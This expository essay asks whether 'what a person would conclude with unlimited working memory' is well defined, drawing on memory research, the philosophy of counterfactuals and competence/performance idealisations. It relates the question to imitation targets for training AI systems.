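# What a person would conclude with unlimited working memory, and whether that is well defined

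## What the question is and why anyone asks it

Working memory is the store in which a person holds and manipulates information while thinking. It has room for only a few items at once, so some material is too large for anyone to consider as a whole, even when each part is easy to understand. The question is what a particular person would conclude about such material without that limit. Psychologists have measured the limit, and philosophers have argued over whether questions of this form have answers. The question matters in practice to artificial intelligence researchers because some proposals would train AI systems to imitate the conclusion the person would reach without the limit.

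A reader with 400 witness statements about a warehouse fire might have to answer three questions. The first is whether the statements are jointly consistent, meaning that all of them could be true together, which is a matter of logic. The second is whether the account they give is credible, which is a matter of weighing evidence. The third is what penalty the person responsible deserves, which is a matter of value.

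A reader can't settle any of this by taking the statements one at a time. Suppose one witness puts the departure of a van before the alarm, another puts the alarm before the power cut, and a third puts the power cut before the van's departure. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. A reader who compared all 79,800 pairs of statements would still miss the contradiction, and there are more than ten million sets of three. Judging credibility also requires considering many statements together. A detail that appears in thirty statements counts for a lot if the witnesses never met, but for very little if they all heard it from one neighbour, and the only sign of the neighbour may be a passing remark in statement 212. The penalty depends on how the reader weighs the provocation some witnesses describe against the harm others describe, and there is no independent check on the result.

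### How much a person can hold

Theories of working memory differ, but Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory and Attention*, finds broad agreement that the term refers to whatever keeps available the mental representations a person currently needs for a task. The most familiar measure is digit span. An experimenter shows a series of digits one by one, the participant repeats them in order, and the series gets longer until the participant fails. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, ran this test on 50 people and found an average span of 6.88 digits. Other tests require people to manipulate the material as well as remember it. In reverse digit span, they repeat the series backwards, and in the n-back task, they watch a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier.

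*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) made the number seven famous, but its more lasting point was that the number of items people can remember varies far less than the amount of information in them. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely alternatives. A binary digit carries one bit, a decimal digit about 3.3, and a word drawn from a list of 1,000 about 10. If memory held a fixed number of bits, someone who could remember seven decimal digits, or about 23 bits, would remember about 23 binary digits but only two or three such words. In the experiments Miller described, people remembered about nine binary digits and about five words.

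Miller called these items chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person stores and recalls as one unit. For example, the letters IBM are a single chunk to anyone who knows the company. With practice, people can make their chunks larger, and so remember more without holding more chunks. Miller reported that the psychologist Sidney Smith practiced renaming each group of three binary digits as one digit from 0 to 7, so that 101000100 became 504. Smith could remember 12 of these new digits, which represent 36 binary digits, and with groups of four or five he could remember about 40 binary digits.

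That makes seven a doubtful estimate of memory capacity itself, since people regroup and silently rehearse items whenever they can. According to Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, rather little research on the numerical limit was done in the 40 or so years after Miller's paper. Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) then combined results from conditions in which people could not regroup or rehearse, and put the limit at three to five chunks, averaging about four. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, give a similar limit of three or four items or well-learned chunks. They cite earlier work in which people prevented from rehearsing recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a familiar pair.

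One common way to estimate the limit requires no recall. A participant briefly sees N coloured squares, then sees them again and says whether one marked square has changed colour. Suppose the participant remembers k of the squares, always answers correctly about those, and guesses "changed" with probability g for the rest. The rate of detected changes is H = k/N + (1 − k/N)g, and the rate of correct "no change" answers is C = k/N + (1 − k/N)(1 − g). Adding the two equations eliminates g and gives k = N(H + C − 1). For someone who sees eight squares, detects 75% of the changes and correctly identifies 70% of the unchanged squares, k = 8 × (0.75 + 0.70 − 1) = 3.6.

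*Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) sets out this formula and describes a rival tradition, associated with the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone, whose estimates are nearer seven. Pascual-Leone counts the mental operations a person is keeping active as well as the items they operate on. When Morra and colleagues compared a task from that tradition with the coloured squares, the estimates correlated but differed by about one unit. They suggest that the squares task requires an operation, something like rehearsal, that takes up one unit and that the formula does not count.

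Researchers also disagree about whether capacity can be counted in items. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* contrasts "slots" theories, on which a person stores about four items precisely and loses the rest, with "resource" theories, on which a person can store any number of items but each addition makes all of them less precise. Capacity also varies with the type of material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of around eight for digits and six for concrete words, but only one or two for pictures of shaded cubes. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit falls on the temporary links between items. As Oberauer's word lists got longer, participants increasingly confused one word on the list with another but very rarely produced a word from outside it.

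This matters mainly for what "more capacity" would mean, since the gap between a real reader and the 400 statements is enormous on any count. A reader who remembers that somebody saw the van, but not which witness, has kept the item and lost a link. Room for more items would not help that reader unless it came with room for more links.

The limit applies to reasoning as well as to recall. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports an experiment in which people interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. For example, how much a witness's distance from the fire weakens their testimony might depend on the light, and that dependence might differ between witnesses who knew the building and those who did not. Such problems are hard to split into smaller ones because all the variables jointly affect the answer. Accuracy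 and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The graphs stayed in view, so forgetting the data cannot fully explain the decline.

### What more working memory would leave unchanged

"Unlimited memory" suggests a person who has read everything and overlooks nothing. Unlimited working memory, taken literally, gives much less than that.

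Giving a person unlimited working memory does not change their long-term memory, which holds what they have learned over a lifetime, so they would know no more than before about how fires spread or why witnesses lie. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* puts the duration of short-term storage at about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses the material. A real reader of the 400 statements will still know a good deal about them a week later, because that knowledge is in long-term memory, but can retrieve only a little of it at a time. A better long-term memory would make retrieval more reliable, but it would not let the reader consider more of the results together.

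Unlimited working memory doesn't change how long reading takes, either. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) estimates from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, if each statement runs to 1,000 words, the file takes 28 hours to read once, not counting time to think.

Attention is harder to separate from working memory. Some psychologists use the word for a limited resource that a person divides among mental tasks, others for the selection of what to process first. If attention is selection, the reader could hold all 400 statements and still never turn to the remark about the neighbour. If attention is a resource, and a shortage of it limits working memory, then nobody can enlarge working memory without changing attention too. Oberauer finds considerable support for a resource that storage and processing share,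 since the two interfere with each other even when their contents are quite different. But holding a memory load interferes less with other tasks after a few seconds, which is odd if holding it uses up the resource throughout. So it remains unclear whether a person could have more working memory but the same attention.

### Stating the counterfactual

A counterfactual is a claim or question about how things would be if something were different. Here the difference is in the person's capacity. In the notation used here, m is how much a reasoner can hold in working memory at once, in whatever unit is in use, and x is the input, which includes both the material and the question about it. J_m(x) is the conclusion a given person would reach on input x if their capacity were m. If m is counted in chunks, the reader's actual verdict on the fire is roughly J_4(x), which anyone can learn by giving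 the reader the file and waiting. The verdict the reader would reach with room for all 400 statements is J_m(x) for some far larger m, and nobody can learn it this way.

The notation makes J look like a function, but whether it returns exactly one value for each m and x is in dispute. "If their capacity were m" leaves open how the person got the extra capacity and what else about them stayed the same. A specification is a full statement of such details. The counterfactual is determinate for a given input if every reasonable specification leads to the same answer.

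Whether the question has an answer is separate from whether anyone could find it. The reader would very plausibly have said something definite if the statements had arrived in the reverse order, but the reader has now read them, so nobody can run that experiment. Ignorance of this sort is ordinary and does not count against there being a fact. Equally, an argument that J_m(x) is definite would not give an engineer the examples of it that they need. Confusing the two issues leads people to reject the idea because they cannot test it, or to think they have made it usable when they have only shown that it makes sense.

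Even a well-defined answer might not be a good one. Suppose the reader distrusts dock workers but applies this distrust unevenly, because they often forget who does what for a living. With every statement in view, the same reader might discount every dock worker and reach a conclusion that is definite, perhaps predictable by others, and worse than the one they reach now. The reader could also get the consistency question wrong if they had a vast memory but a weak grasp of logic. Whether all 400 statements can be true together does not depend on the reader, so J_m(x) can be checked against a correct answer. For the penalty there may be no such external standard, which is why it is tempting to treat the enlarged reader's verdict as the standard.

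### Why anyone wants the answer

An imitation learner is a system that engineers train to produce what a person would produce on the same input. The behaviour they want it to match, actual or hypothetical, is the imitation target. For short inputs, they can easily get the target by asking the person and recording the reply. This becomes difficult when the system can take in more than the person can. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation for a language model released in September 2026, lists a context window (the amount of text the model can work on at once) of one million tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. The 400 statements, at two or three pages each, would take up less than half of that.

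If such a system's job is to judge as its teacher would, it could reproduce the teacher's actual verdict on the fire, but that verdict partly reflects which statements the teacher happened to remember on the last afternoon. It could instead aim at the truth, which works for judging consistency but gives little guidance on the penalty. Saying what the teacher would say if they could take in everything at once looks better than either. This keeps the teacher's values and standards of evidence, and removes only a memory limit that the teacher would presumably be glad to lose. Several proposals for training AI systems build on versions of this idea, including those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

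The problem remains if nobody states the target, because the system will still produce some verdict on the long file. We also cannot assume that a system that imitates people has their limits. Wang and colleagues tested nine language models, which repeated up to twenty digits without error. Telling the models to simulate a human participant did not bring their digit-span scores any closer to human scores.

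The main worry about the idea is that people reason as they do partly because they can hold so little in mind. A real reader of the 400 statements boils each one down to a phrase, builds a story out of the phrases, and tests later statements against the story. Miller thought that this kind of recoding into words was "the very lifeblood of the thought processes", and remarked that the distortions in eyewitness testimony follow from the particular recoding each witness used, which depends on the witness's whole life history. If so, the way a person condenses material is a large part of what makes a judgement theirs, and a reader who could hold everything would have little reason to condense. In one task used by Morra and colleagues, people had to respond to every relevant feature of a figure, out of nine they had learned. Checking all nine in turn would be efficient, but very few adults seem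 to do it, and Morra and colleagues suggest that a person would need a very large working memory even to discover the method. Extra capacity might therefore lead people to use a different method, rather than the same one with fewer slips. Experiments on strategy would be needed to find out how often that happens, but the possibility is enough to put the imitation target in doubt, because removing the limit may replace the reasoning that it was supposed to reveal.

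## Choosing what to change: how much memory, added how and when

To say what the reader of the 400 statements would conclude with a larger working memory, we have to specify five things: how much memory the reader gains, by what means, from what date, with how much practice, and what else about the reader stays the same. Each can change the verdict, as the credibility question shows. Suppose the detail thirty witnesses share is a van leaving the yard at speed just before the alarm, and most of them heard about it from the neighbour mentioned in statement 212. Several of the thirty also mention a broken tail light, but another statement shows that the neighbour saw the van only from the front.

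### The five choices

With room for thirty statements, the reader could hold all the reports of the van together and might be impressed by their agreement. With room for the whole file, the reader might connect those reports with the neighbour and stop believing them. With still more room, the reader might work out that the tail light can't have come from the neighbour, and believe the account again. So the amount of memory matters, but adding more doesn't have to move the reader steadily towards one verdict.

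Giving a reader "just enough memory for this file" still requires choosing an amount. The reader needs input storage to hold the file and workspace to hold intermediate thoughts about it. If the 400 statements exactly filled the reader's memory, there would be no room left to think about them. How much workspace is enough depends on how the reader works. Tracing who might have talked to whom could mean considering every pair of witnesses, while asking whether the story is coherent takes far less workspace. Specifying "any finite amount" avoids choosing a number, but it describes a series of imagined readers, one for each amount of memory m, whose verdicts may differ.

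How memory is added matters even when the amount is the same. If the reader gains more slots, the remark in statement 212 stays in mind as a separate item. If the reader still has four chunks but can pack a hundred statements into each, they have to group the statements somehow. Grouping them by where each witness stood would bring out disagreements about the view from the gate, but it would scatter the neighbour's acquaintances across all four groups. Chunks also depend on knowledge, since the letters IBM form a single chunk only for someone who recognises the name, so a reader with larger chunks would probably have to know more.

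Longer retention, where items last for hours without rehearsal instead of seconds, would help little if the limit is on the number of items, because statement 213 would still push out statement 212. Instant lookup would make any statement immediately available, but only if the reader thought to look for it. Someone who never wondered whether the witnesses had talked to each other would never look up the remark about the neighbour, and would go on finding the account credible.

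The earlier the extra memory is added, the more of the reader's life it affects. *Evolution of Working Memory* (Carruthers, 2014) describes working memory as fundamental to learning, understanding speech and text, planning and deliberate reasoning. A reader who had the larger memory from birth would have spent decades learning different things, perhaps including a great deal about how rumours spread. A reader who gets it today keeps their own past but has no practice using it. If the extra memory lasts only while they read, they may lose it before they write the verdict. They would then have to condense their reasons into a few chunks, and might give up a conclusion because they could no longer reconstruct the argument for it.

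On the first day with a larger memory, most readers would probably still reduce each statement to a phrase and lose the remark about the neighbour. Practice might change that, but practice is different from capacity. Evidence Based Education's *How limited is working memory capacity* points out that people who train on a memory task get better at that task, which does not show that their working memory has grown. The choice of practice cases also matters. A year of fraud trials, with the truth revealed at the end of each, would leave the reader suspicious of witnesses who agree about the fire, while a year of road accidents would lead the same reader to expect honest mistakes. Practice without feedback would teach fewer such lessons, but it might also fail to teach the reader to use the memory well.

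We also have to decide what to hold fixed. We can't hold fixed everything except memory, though that would be the natural choice. Lewis (1973) explains why in *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility*: "Differences never come singly, but in infinite multitudes." If Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, his ambitions or the orders in his camp might also have been different, and the sound of the oars certainly would have been.

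The reader of the file believes, correctly, that they can't keep it all in mind. If they gain the memory but keep the belief, they will distrust their sense of having seen everything. They also treat agreement among many witnesses as strong evidence, which is sensible for someone who can't trace who talked to whom. Whether the thirty reports outweigh the remark about the neighbour may depend on whether they keep this habit. Their values also affect whom they believe, because how sure they must be before believing an accusation depends partly on how bad they think it is to accuse an innocent person.

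### What makes a "would" statement true

Philosophers have tried to give general rules for which changes an "if" clause brings with it. *A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker, 1968) begins with how a person might decide whether to believe an "if" statement. They add the "if" clause to their beliefs, adjust the others just enough to keep them consistent, and then check whether the rest of the statement is true. To turn this into an account of truth, Stalnaker replaces the set of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could be. A selection function f takes the "if" clause A and the actual world w, and returns one world f(A, w) where A is true and everything else is as close as possible to w. "If A were true, C would be true" is true when C is true in f(A, w).

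Since the function returns a single world, and C is either true or false there, either "if A, then C" or "if A, then not C" must be true. This principle, which philosophers call conditional excluded middle, implies that the reader with a larger memory either would find the account credible or would not, which seems to guarantee that the question has an answer. But Stalnaker did not think the formal rules picked out one selection function. The choice of function depends on the context in which someone speaks.

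The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with an example from W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Someone might say the bomb when discussing Caesar's brutality, but catapults when discussing his weapons. Similarly, a lawyer asking whether the reader overlooked something would hold the reader's habits fixed, while a psychologist asking how memory affects thinking would let them change.

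Lewis objected that even in a settled context, two worlds might be equally close. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility need be closer to the facts. Lewis therefore required C to be true in every closest world. On this rule, it is true that the composers would have been either both French or both Italian, but false that they would both have been French and false that they would both have been Italian. Similarly, if the reader with more slots and the reader with instant lookup are equally close to the real one, and only the second finds the account credible, then "the reader would find it credible" and "the reader would not find it credible" are both false.

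The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluation offers a compromise. A statement is determinately true if it is true under every admissible choice, determinately false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. Here each choice selects one of the tied worlds. In each world the reader either finds the account credible or doesn't, so conditional excluded middle survives, but neither verdict is determinately true. Lewis noted that a counterfactual is true by this method exactly when it is true by the rule that allows ties. The two methods differ only in whether the remaining statements count as false or as neither true nor false. Either way, an engineer looking for an imitation target has no verdict to copy. Calling J_m(x) determinate applies the same test to specifications instead of tied worlds.

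The approaches differ more over "might". For Lewis, "the reader might have found it credible" denies that the reader would not have found it credible, so a tie can make it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, Stalnaker later suggested that such a statement usually means that, for all anyone knows, the reader would have found it credible. So two people can agree that the verdict "might" have gone either way when one means that there is no fact about what it would have been and the other means that nobody knows that fact.

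The same entry gives an argument for conditional excluded middle from probability. Most people judge it 50% likely that a fair coin nobody ever flipped would have landed heads if flipped, and 50% likely that it would have landed tails. These claims can't both be true, so their probabilities add, and it seems 100% likely that one of them is true. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, describe the principle as implying that there is a fact about how an unflipped coin would have landed, and report that it has recently gained support from linguistic evidence. If they are right about what it implies, someone might hope to say that the reader would find the account credible with 70% probability, and train a system on that. But the 50% figure is supported by experience with coins, and nothing comparable supports a figure for how likely the extra memory is to come as slots instead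 of instant lookup.

It is also hard to say what makes one world closer than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis at first relied on the ordinary idea of overall similarity, and Kit Fine objected with a case about President Nixon. If Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles looks much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war does. The same problem arises for the reader. A world in which the reader gains a huge memory and happens to reach the same verdict is more like ours than one in which the verdict changes and a trial goes the other way, so if closeness means overall similarity, extra memory would tend to change nothing.

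In 1979 Lewis ranked the criteria for judging how close a possible world is to the actual one. The first is to avoid large, widespread violations of natural law, the second is to maximise the region that exactly matches the actual world, and the third is to avoid even small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. Because exact match includes the past, later changes rank higher, so adding the memory today seems to rank above adding it from birth. But suddenly giving an adult brain room for 400 statements might take a large violation of natural law. If a small genetic difference could produce the same memory from birth, that change might rank higher, despite the decades of changed life that would follow.

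Lewis did not consider such vagueness a fault, because ordinary counterfactuals are also vague. But he granted that a counterfactual based on comparative similarity "has no place in the language of the exact sciences", which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to turn one into training data.

### Enough memory and infinite memory

So far we have assumed that there is always at least one closest world. Lewis named this the Limit Assumption and rejected it. Suppose he were over seven feet tall. A world where he is seven feet and half an inch is closer than one where he is seven feet and one inch, a world where he is seven feet and a quarter of an inch is closer still, and so on without end. If no world is closest, then every claim is trivially true in all the closest worlds. The rule that allows ties then implies that if Lewis were over seven feet tall, anything would be true, even that he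 was under six feet tall.

The fix is to compare worlds without looking for a closest one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the resulting rule that "if A, then C" is true when some world with both A and C is closer than any world with A but not C.

Not everyone accepts that the repair is necessary. Stalnaker replied that in most contexts such tiny differences don't affect similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also applies an objection that John Pollock and Hans Herzberger developed to Lewis's example of a line one inch long. On Lewis's view, if the line were longer than an inch, it would be less than 1½ inches long, less than 1⅓, less than 1¼, and so on for every fraction in the series. Together, these seem to imply that it would be no more than an inch long, which is absurd.

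"Enough memory" is workable whether memory comes in whole slots or is a continuous resource. If it comes in slots, and the specification says how much storage and workspace the task needs, there is a smallest sufficient number. Other things being equal, the closest reader has exactly that many slots, which may be a poor choice because that reader has the least spare memory for reconsidering. If memory is continuous, there may be no closest reader with "more than" a given amount, but Lewis's repaired rule still gives an answer as long as all such readers close enough to the threshold reach the same conclusion.

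"Infinite memory" raises a different problem from Lewis's seven-foot cases, which all satisfy the "if" clause and come closer and closer to the actual world. Readers with room for a thousand statements, a million or a billion never satisfy the clause "if the reader had infinite memory", and each is further from the actual reader than the one before. The repaired rule only considers worlds where the clause is true, so it can't use these readers to decide whether the conditional is true.

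Whether there are any worlds in which the reader has infinite memory depends on what counts as possible. A mathematician can describe a reasoner with infinite memory without contradiction, but a finite human brain plausibly can't be one. If the specification requires the reader to keep a human brain, the "if" clause may be impossible. On the standard accounts, every counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is true. Stalnaker gets this result by having his selection function pick an absurd world, in which everything is true. It would then be true both that the reader with infinite memory would find the account credible and that they would not. Philosophers call such statements vacuously true, and they are useless as a guide to anyone's judgement.

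Some philosophers reject vacuous truth because claims like "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger" sound false. They add impossible worlds to the theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports continuing disagreement about what would make one impossible world closer than another. Dropping the requirement of a human brain avoids the contradiction but leaves open what would determine the new mind's answers. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this question about enlarged brains. We can also define the infinite verdict as whatever the finite readers eventually settle on, if they do settle, without imagining an infinite reader.

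### A parallel case: body weight and mortality

The problem of means also arises in epidemiology. Many observational studies, which don't assign people treatments, estimated that obesity has a strong effect on mortality. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that these studies don't meet a condition required for causal conclusions, because they don't specify which ways of changing body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) they are comparing.

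The condition is called consistency. Y(a) is the outcome a person would have if their exposure were a, and consistency requires that a person whose exposure actually is a has the outcome Y(a). This assumes that Y(a) is one definite outcome. Someone could reach a body mass index of 22 through exercise, surgery or heavy smoking, and could live to a different age in each case. In that case, there is no single value for how long they would live with an index of 22, and no single effect of having that index instead of 30. Specifying the intervention, such as an hour of exercise a day, makes the effect well defined.

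The same argument applies to working memory. "Capacity for 400 statements" is a state, like a body mass index of 22, and the reader could reach it through more slots or larger chunks, with different results. *Paper 1* (Jones, 2024), a summary of Hernán and Taubman's article, lists two further conditions. Exchangeability means that the groups being compared would have fared alike under the same exposure. Positivity means that people of every relevant kind have some chance of each exposure. Studies of weight can at least look for people at both levels, but nobody has a working memory that holds 400 statements, so positivity fails. This makes the verdict harder to estimate but not undefined. The more serious charge, that the verdict is undefined, comes from not specifying how the capacity is increased.

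A common reply is that the argument confuses an effect with the tools for producing it. Surgery to change someone's weight may have side effects, but these come from the surgery and don't show that weight has no effect of its own. Structural equation models, in which each variable depends on certain others through an equation, make this reply precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that to evaluate "if A were true" in such a model, one cuts every connection leading into the variable for A, sets that variable to the required value, and recalculates everything that depends on it. This can be done without specifying what surgery or diet would produce the change.

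The reply is right that a specification doesn't have to include a technique for enlarging brains, so the lack of one is no objection. But the model needs a variable to set, and "memory capacity" may not be a single variable. If four hundred slots and four enormous chunks lead to different verdicts about the van, the total amount of memory doesn't determine the verdict. The model then needs separate variables for slots and chunk size, and someone has to decide which one to change. Similarly, if a kilogram of muscle and a kilogram of fat affect health differently, setting a person's total weight doesn't determine the effect on their health.

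### The conditional fallacy

Even a complete specification can go wrong if someone uses it to define a fact about the actual reader. Some definitions explain a present fact by what would happen under certain conditions. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, found that philosophers who give such definitions often overlook the possibility that bringing about those conditions could change the fact itself. He found this mistake in several theories of knowledge and in John Rawls's definition of "good".

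In *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, Girard and Moretti illustrate the fallacy with an electric wire. Suppose a wire is defined as live if current would flow from it to a conductor that touched it. A dead wire is then connected to a device that makes it live the instant a conductor touches it. Current would flow on contact, so the definition counts the wire as live even before contact, when it is dead.

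In general, let p be the fact to be defined, q the condition and r the result, and suppose that in every possible world p is true exactly when r would be true if q were. Suppose also that p is actually false but would be true if q were. Then p is true in w, the closest world where q is true. By the definition, r would be true in w if q were, and q is true in w, so r is true in w too. Since w is the closest world where q is true, it is true in the actual world that r would be true if q were. By the definition, p is then actually true, which contradicts the assumption that it is false.

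Suppose the reader must decide whether to rely on their own reading of the file or ask a colleague to check it. They should ask, because the file is too large for them. If they could hold the whole file in mind, they would see no need to ask, so defining the right answer as the one they would give with enlarged memory leaves the real reader with bad advice. A more extreme example is the question of whether anyone has ever held all 400 statements in mind at once. The actual answer is no, but the enlarged reader would correctly answer yes, because they would be doing so themselves.

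Girard and Moretti discuss similar arguments against theories that define truth as what a rational enquirer would believe in suitable conditions. They conclude that those arguments depend on controversial metaphysical assumptions, which defenders of these theories can reject. The advice about the colleague is wrong even without such assumptions, because the question is about the limit that the "if" clause removes.

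On the credibility question, if the aim is to find out what the reader's present standards of evidence imply about the van, some ways of adding memory may replace those standards before the reader applies them. The risk is greatest when the reader has the extra memory from birth, because their standards would form under its influence. Long practice with feedback is also risky, since it teaches new standards along with new skills, and larger chunks may bring in new knowledge. There is less risk in adding slots only while the reader works and holding fixed their beliefs about evidence and habits of weighing it. However, the reader is then more likely to summarise as before and leave the new memory unused.

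None of this affects whether the statements are consistent, because that does not depend on the reader. Someone who only wants to know what the changed reader would say, and makes no claim about what the present reader's standards imply, does not commit the fallacy either.

One proposed remedy is to ask the enlarged reader a different question. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood draws on Michael Smith's "advice model" of ideal observer theories, in which an idealised person advises the actual one. If asked what the real reader should do, an enlarged reader could reply that someone with room for four chunks ought to find a colleague. This solves the problem for the question of whether to rely on one's own reading. But an adviser whose standards of evidence have changed will give advice based on the new ones, so for questions of credibility the remedy works only if the specification already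 keeps the reader's standards the same.

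## Separating a person's method of reasoning from the limits on it

If we could separate how a reader reasons from how much they can hold in mind, we could enlarge their memory without changing their standards of evidence. Mathematicians have made this separation for arithmetic, and linguists have tried to make it for grammar. Both used an idealisation, a description of a person with some real limitation removed.

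### A clerk with unlimited paper

In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Alan Turing (1936) set out to define which numbers such a person could calculate by following fixed rules, and he justified his definition on the grounds that human memory is limited. In his model, the person writes symbols on a strip of paper divided into squares, can see only a limited number of squares at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of "states of mind". The current state and the visible symbols determine the next step, in which the person may change a symbol or look at a nearby square, and may enter a new state. The strip can be as long as the calculation requires.

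Turing argued that neither limit reduces what the clerk can calculate. We can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, but we can compare them digit by digit with a pencil. A clerk who seems to need a more complicated state of mind can write more on the strip instead. Turing imagined a clerk who does one step at a sitting, leaves written instructions for the next, and forgets the whole job in between. The logician Kurt Gödel later objected that a mind might keep developing new states without limit, but school arithmetic needs very few of them.

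To add 478 and 356 on paper, a clerk adds 8 and 6, writes 4 and carries 1. The clerk then adds 7, 5 and the carried 1, writes 3 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 and writes 8, which gives 834. Two digits and a carry never come to more than 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. There are a hundred possible pairs of digits and two possible carries, so a table of 200 lines covers every step of every sum. Adding a pair of thousand-digit numbers takes a thousand steps and more paper, but the clerk still holds only one carry from column to column.

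Without paper, the same clerk has to remember both numbers and the part of the answer already found, and will go wrong after a few digits. Those mistakes come from the clerk's limited memory, not from the method. So there is a definite answer the clerk would reach, with enough memory, when adding two numbers of a thousand digits each. This would be true even if the method were faulty. A clerk who believes that 7 + 5 is 13 would get 844 for the sum above, and we can work out what they would get for any other sum, however long.

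But correct answers to short sums don't show that someone has such a method. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares the rule for addition with an electronic circuit that adds numbers of up to n binary digits. Both give the same answers within that range, but handling numbers twice as long takes about twice as many circuit parts and no change to the rule. If the circuit had more parts, its answers would depend on how an engineer connected them.

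### Grammar without memory limits

Linguists made a similar separation for rules that people follow without being able to state them. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, their use of it in real situations. To describe competence, a linguist imagines an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by limited memory, distraction or slips.

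The best-known evidence comes from centre-embedded sentences, in which one clause interrupts another. "The dog that the cat chased ran away" is easy to understand. "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away" is very hard, although it only repeats the same construction, because the listener has to keep both the dog and the cat in mind while waiting for their verbs. "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away" has as many clauses but is easy, because each verb comes soon after the noun it belongs to.

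The mouse, cat and dog examples come from *The language faculty that wasn't* (Christiansen and Chater, 2015), which also reviews the experiments. People start to fail at only two levels of embedding, when one clause interrupts another that is itself an interruption. They read such sentences aloud as if they were lists of random words, struggle to memorise or paraphrase them, and judge them ungrammatical. Researchers have found similar difficulties in French, German, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and Korean, and such sentences are almost entirely absent from speech.

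Chomsky nevertheless counted these sentences as grammatical but "unacceptable." The same rules produce the hard sentence and the easy one, and the difficulty comes from how the rules combine, so a linguist can't exclude the hard one by deleting a rule.

Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, had already given the idea a mathematical form. They describe a procedure that takes a number m and a grammar from a certain class of simple grammars, and produces a finite device that follows the grammar. The device can interpret any sentence with up to m levels of self-embedding, where a phrase sits in the middle of another phrase of the same type. Every sentence has a finite depth, so some m is always enough, and increasing m takes more workspace but no new rules. If people were like this, J_m(x) would be determinate for sentences. A speaker might fail to interpret x when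 m is small, but could interpret it whenever m is at least the sentence's depth.

Miller and Chomsky compare two devices that do arithmetic. One stores the general rules but has little workspace. The other was designed to do only the sums that the first can manage. They behave identically until someone adds memory. Then the first can do longer sums without further teaching, while the second needs a redesign. People improve as soon as they have paper, so Miller and Chomsky conclude that only a device with the general rules is a serious model of a person.

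This is convincing for arithmetic but less so for sentences. A reader with a pencil can match each noun in the hard sentence to its verb, but they may do it with a rule they never use when listening.

### Memory limits as part of the method

Christiansen and Chater reject the idea of an unlimited grammar held back by a fixed memory. They argue that if the same limit held everyone back, people would fail in the same places, but they don't. The same constructions are harder in some languages than in others, yet Spanish and English speakers are very unlikely to have biologically different memories. Training helps both young children and adults understand sentences with a single embedded clause, and people with more education understand complex sentences better. Christiansen and Chater therefore treat handling embedding as a skill that people learn from the sentences they encounter and that extends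 only a little beyond them. On this view, there may be no fact about how a speaker would interpret ten levels of embedding with more memory, because nothing they have learned covers the case.

A defender of competence could reply that practice lets people pack a sentence into fewer chunks, so they can handle harder sentences with the same grammar and the same number of memory slots. This is plausible, but it means that how much a person can hold depends partly on what they have learned, so the limit is no longer independent of the method.

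Chomsky also needed more than a limit on memory size to explain why some sentences are hard to follow. Self-embedding seems to be harder than other ways of nesting one phrase in another, although a device with a small memory could handle both equally well. Chomsky suggested that people find it difficult to start a mental procedure while they are still carrying out the same one. If so, a listener with plenty of memory might still lose track of the mouse, the cat and the dog in a self-embedded sentence.

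*A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure* (Hahn, Futrell and colleagues, 2022) goes further and includes forgetting in its model of how people understand sentences. The reader loses some of the earlier words and uses knowledge of English to guess what they were. Someone who has read "the report that the doctor annoyed the patient" may remember it as "the report by the doctor annoyed the patient". That is already a complete sentence, so the next word, "was", is a surprise. This should happen less often if the sentence begins with "the fact", because "that" follows "fact" about 70% of the time but "report" only about 0.7% of the time.

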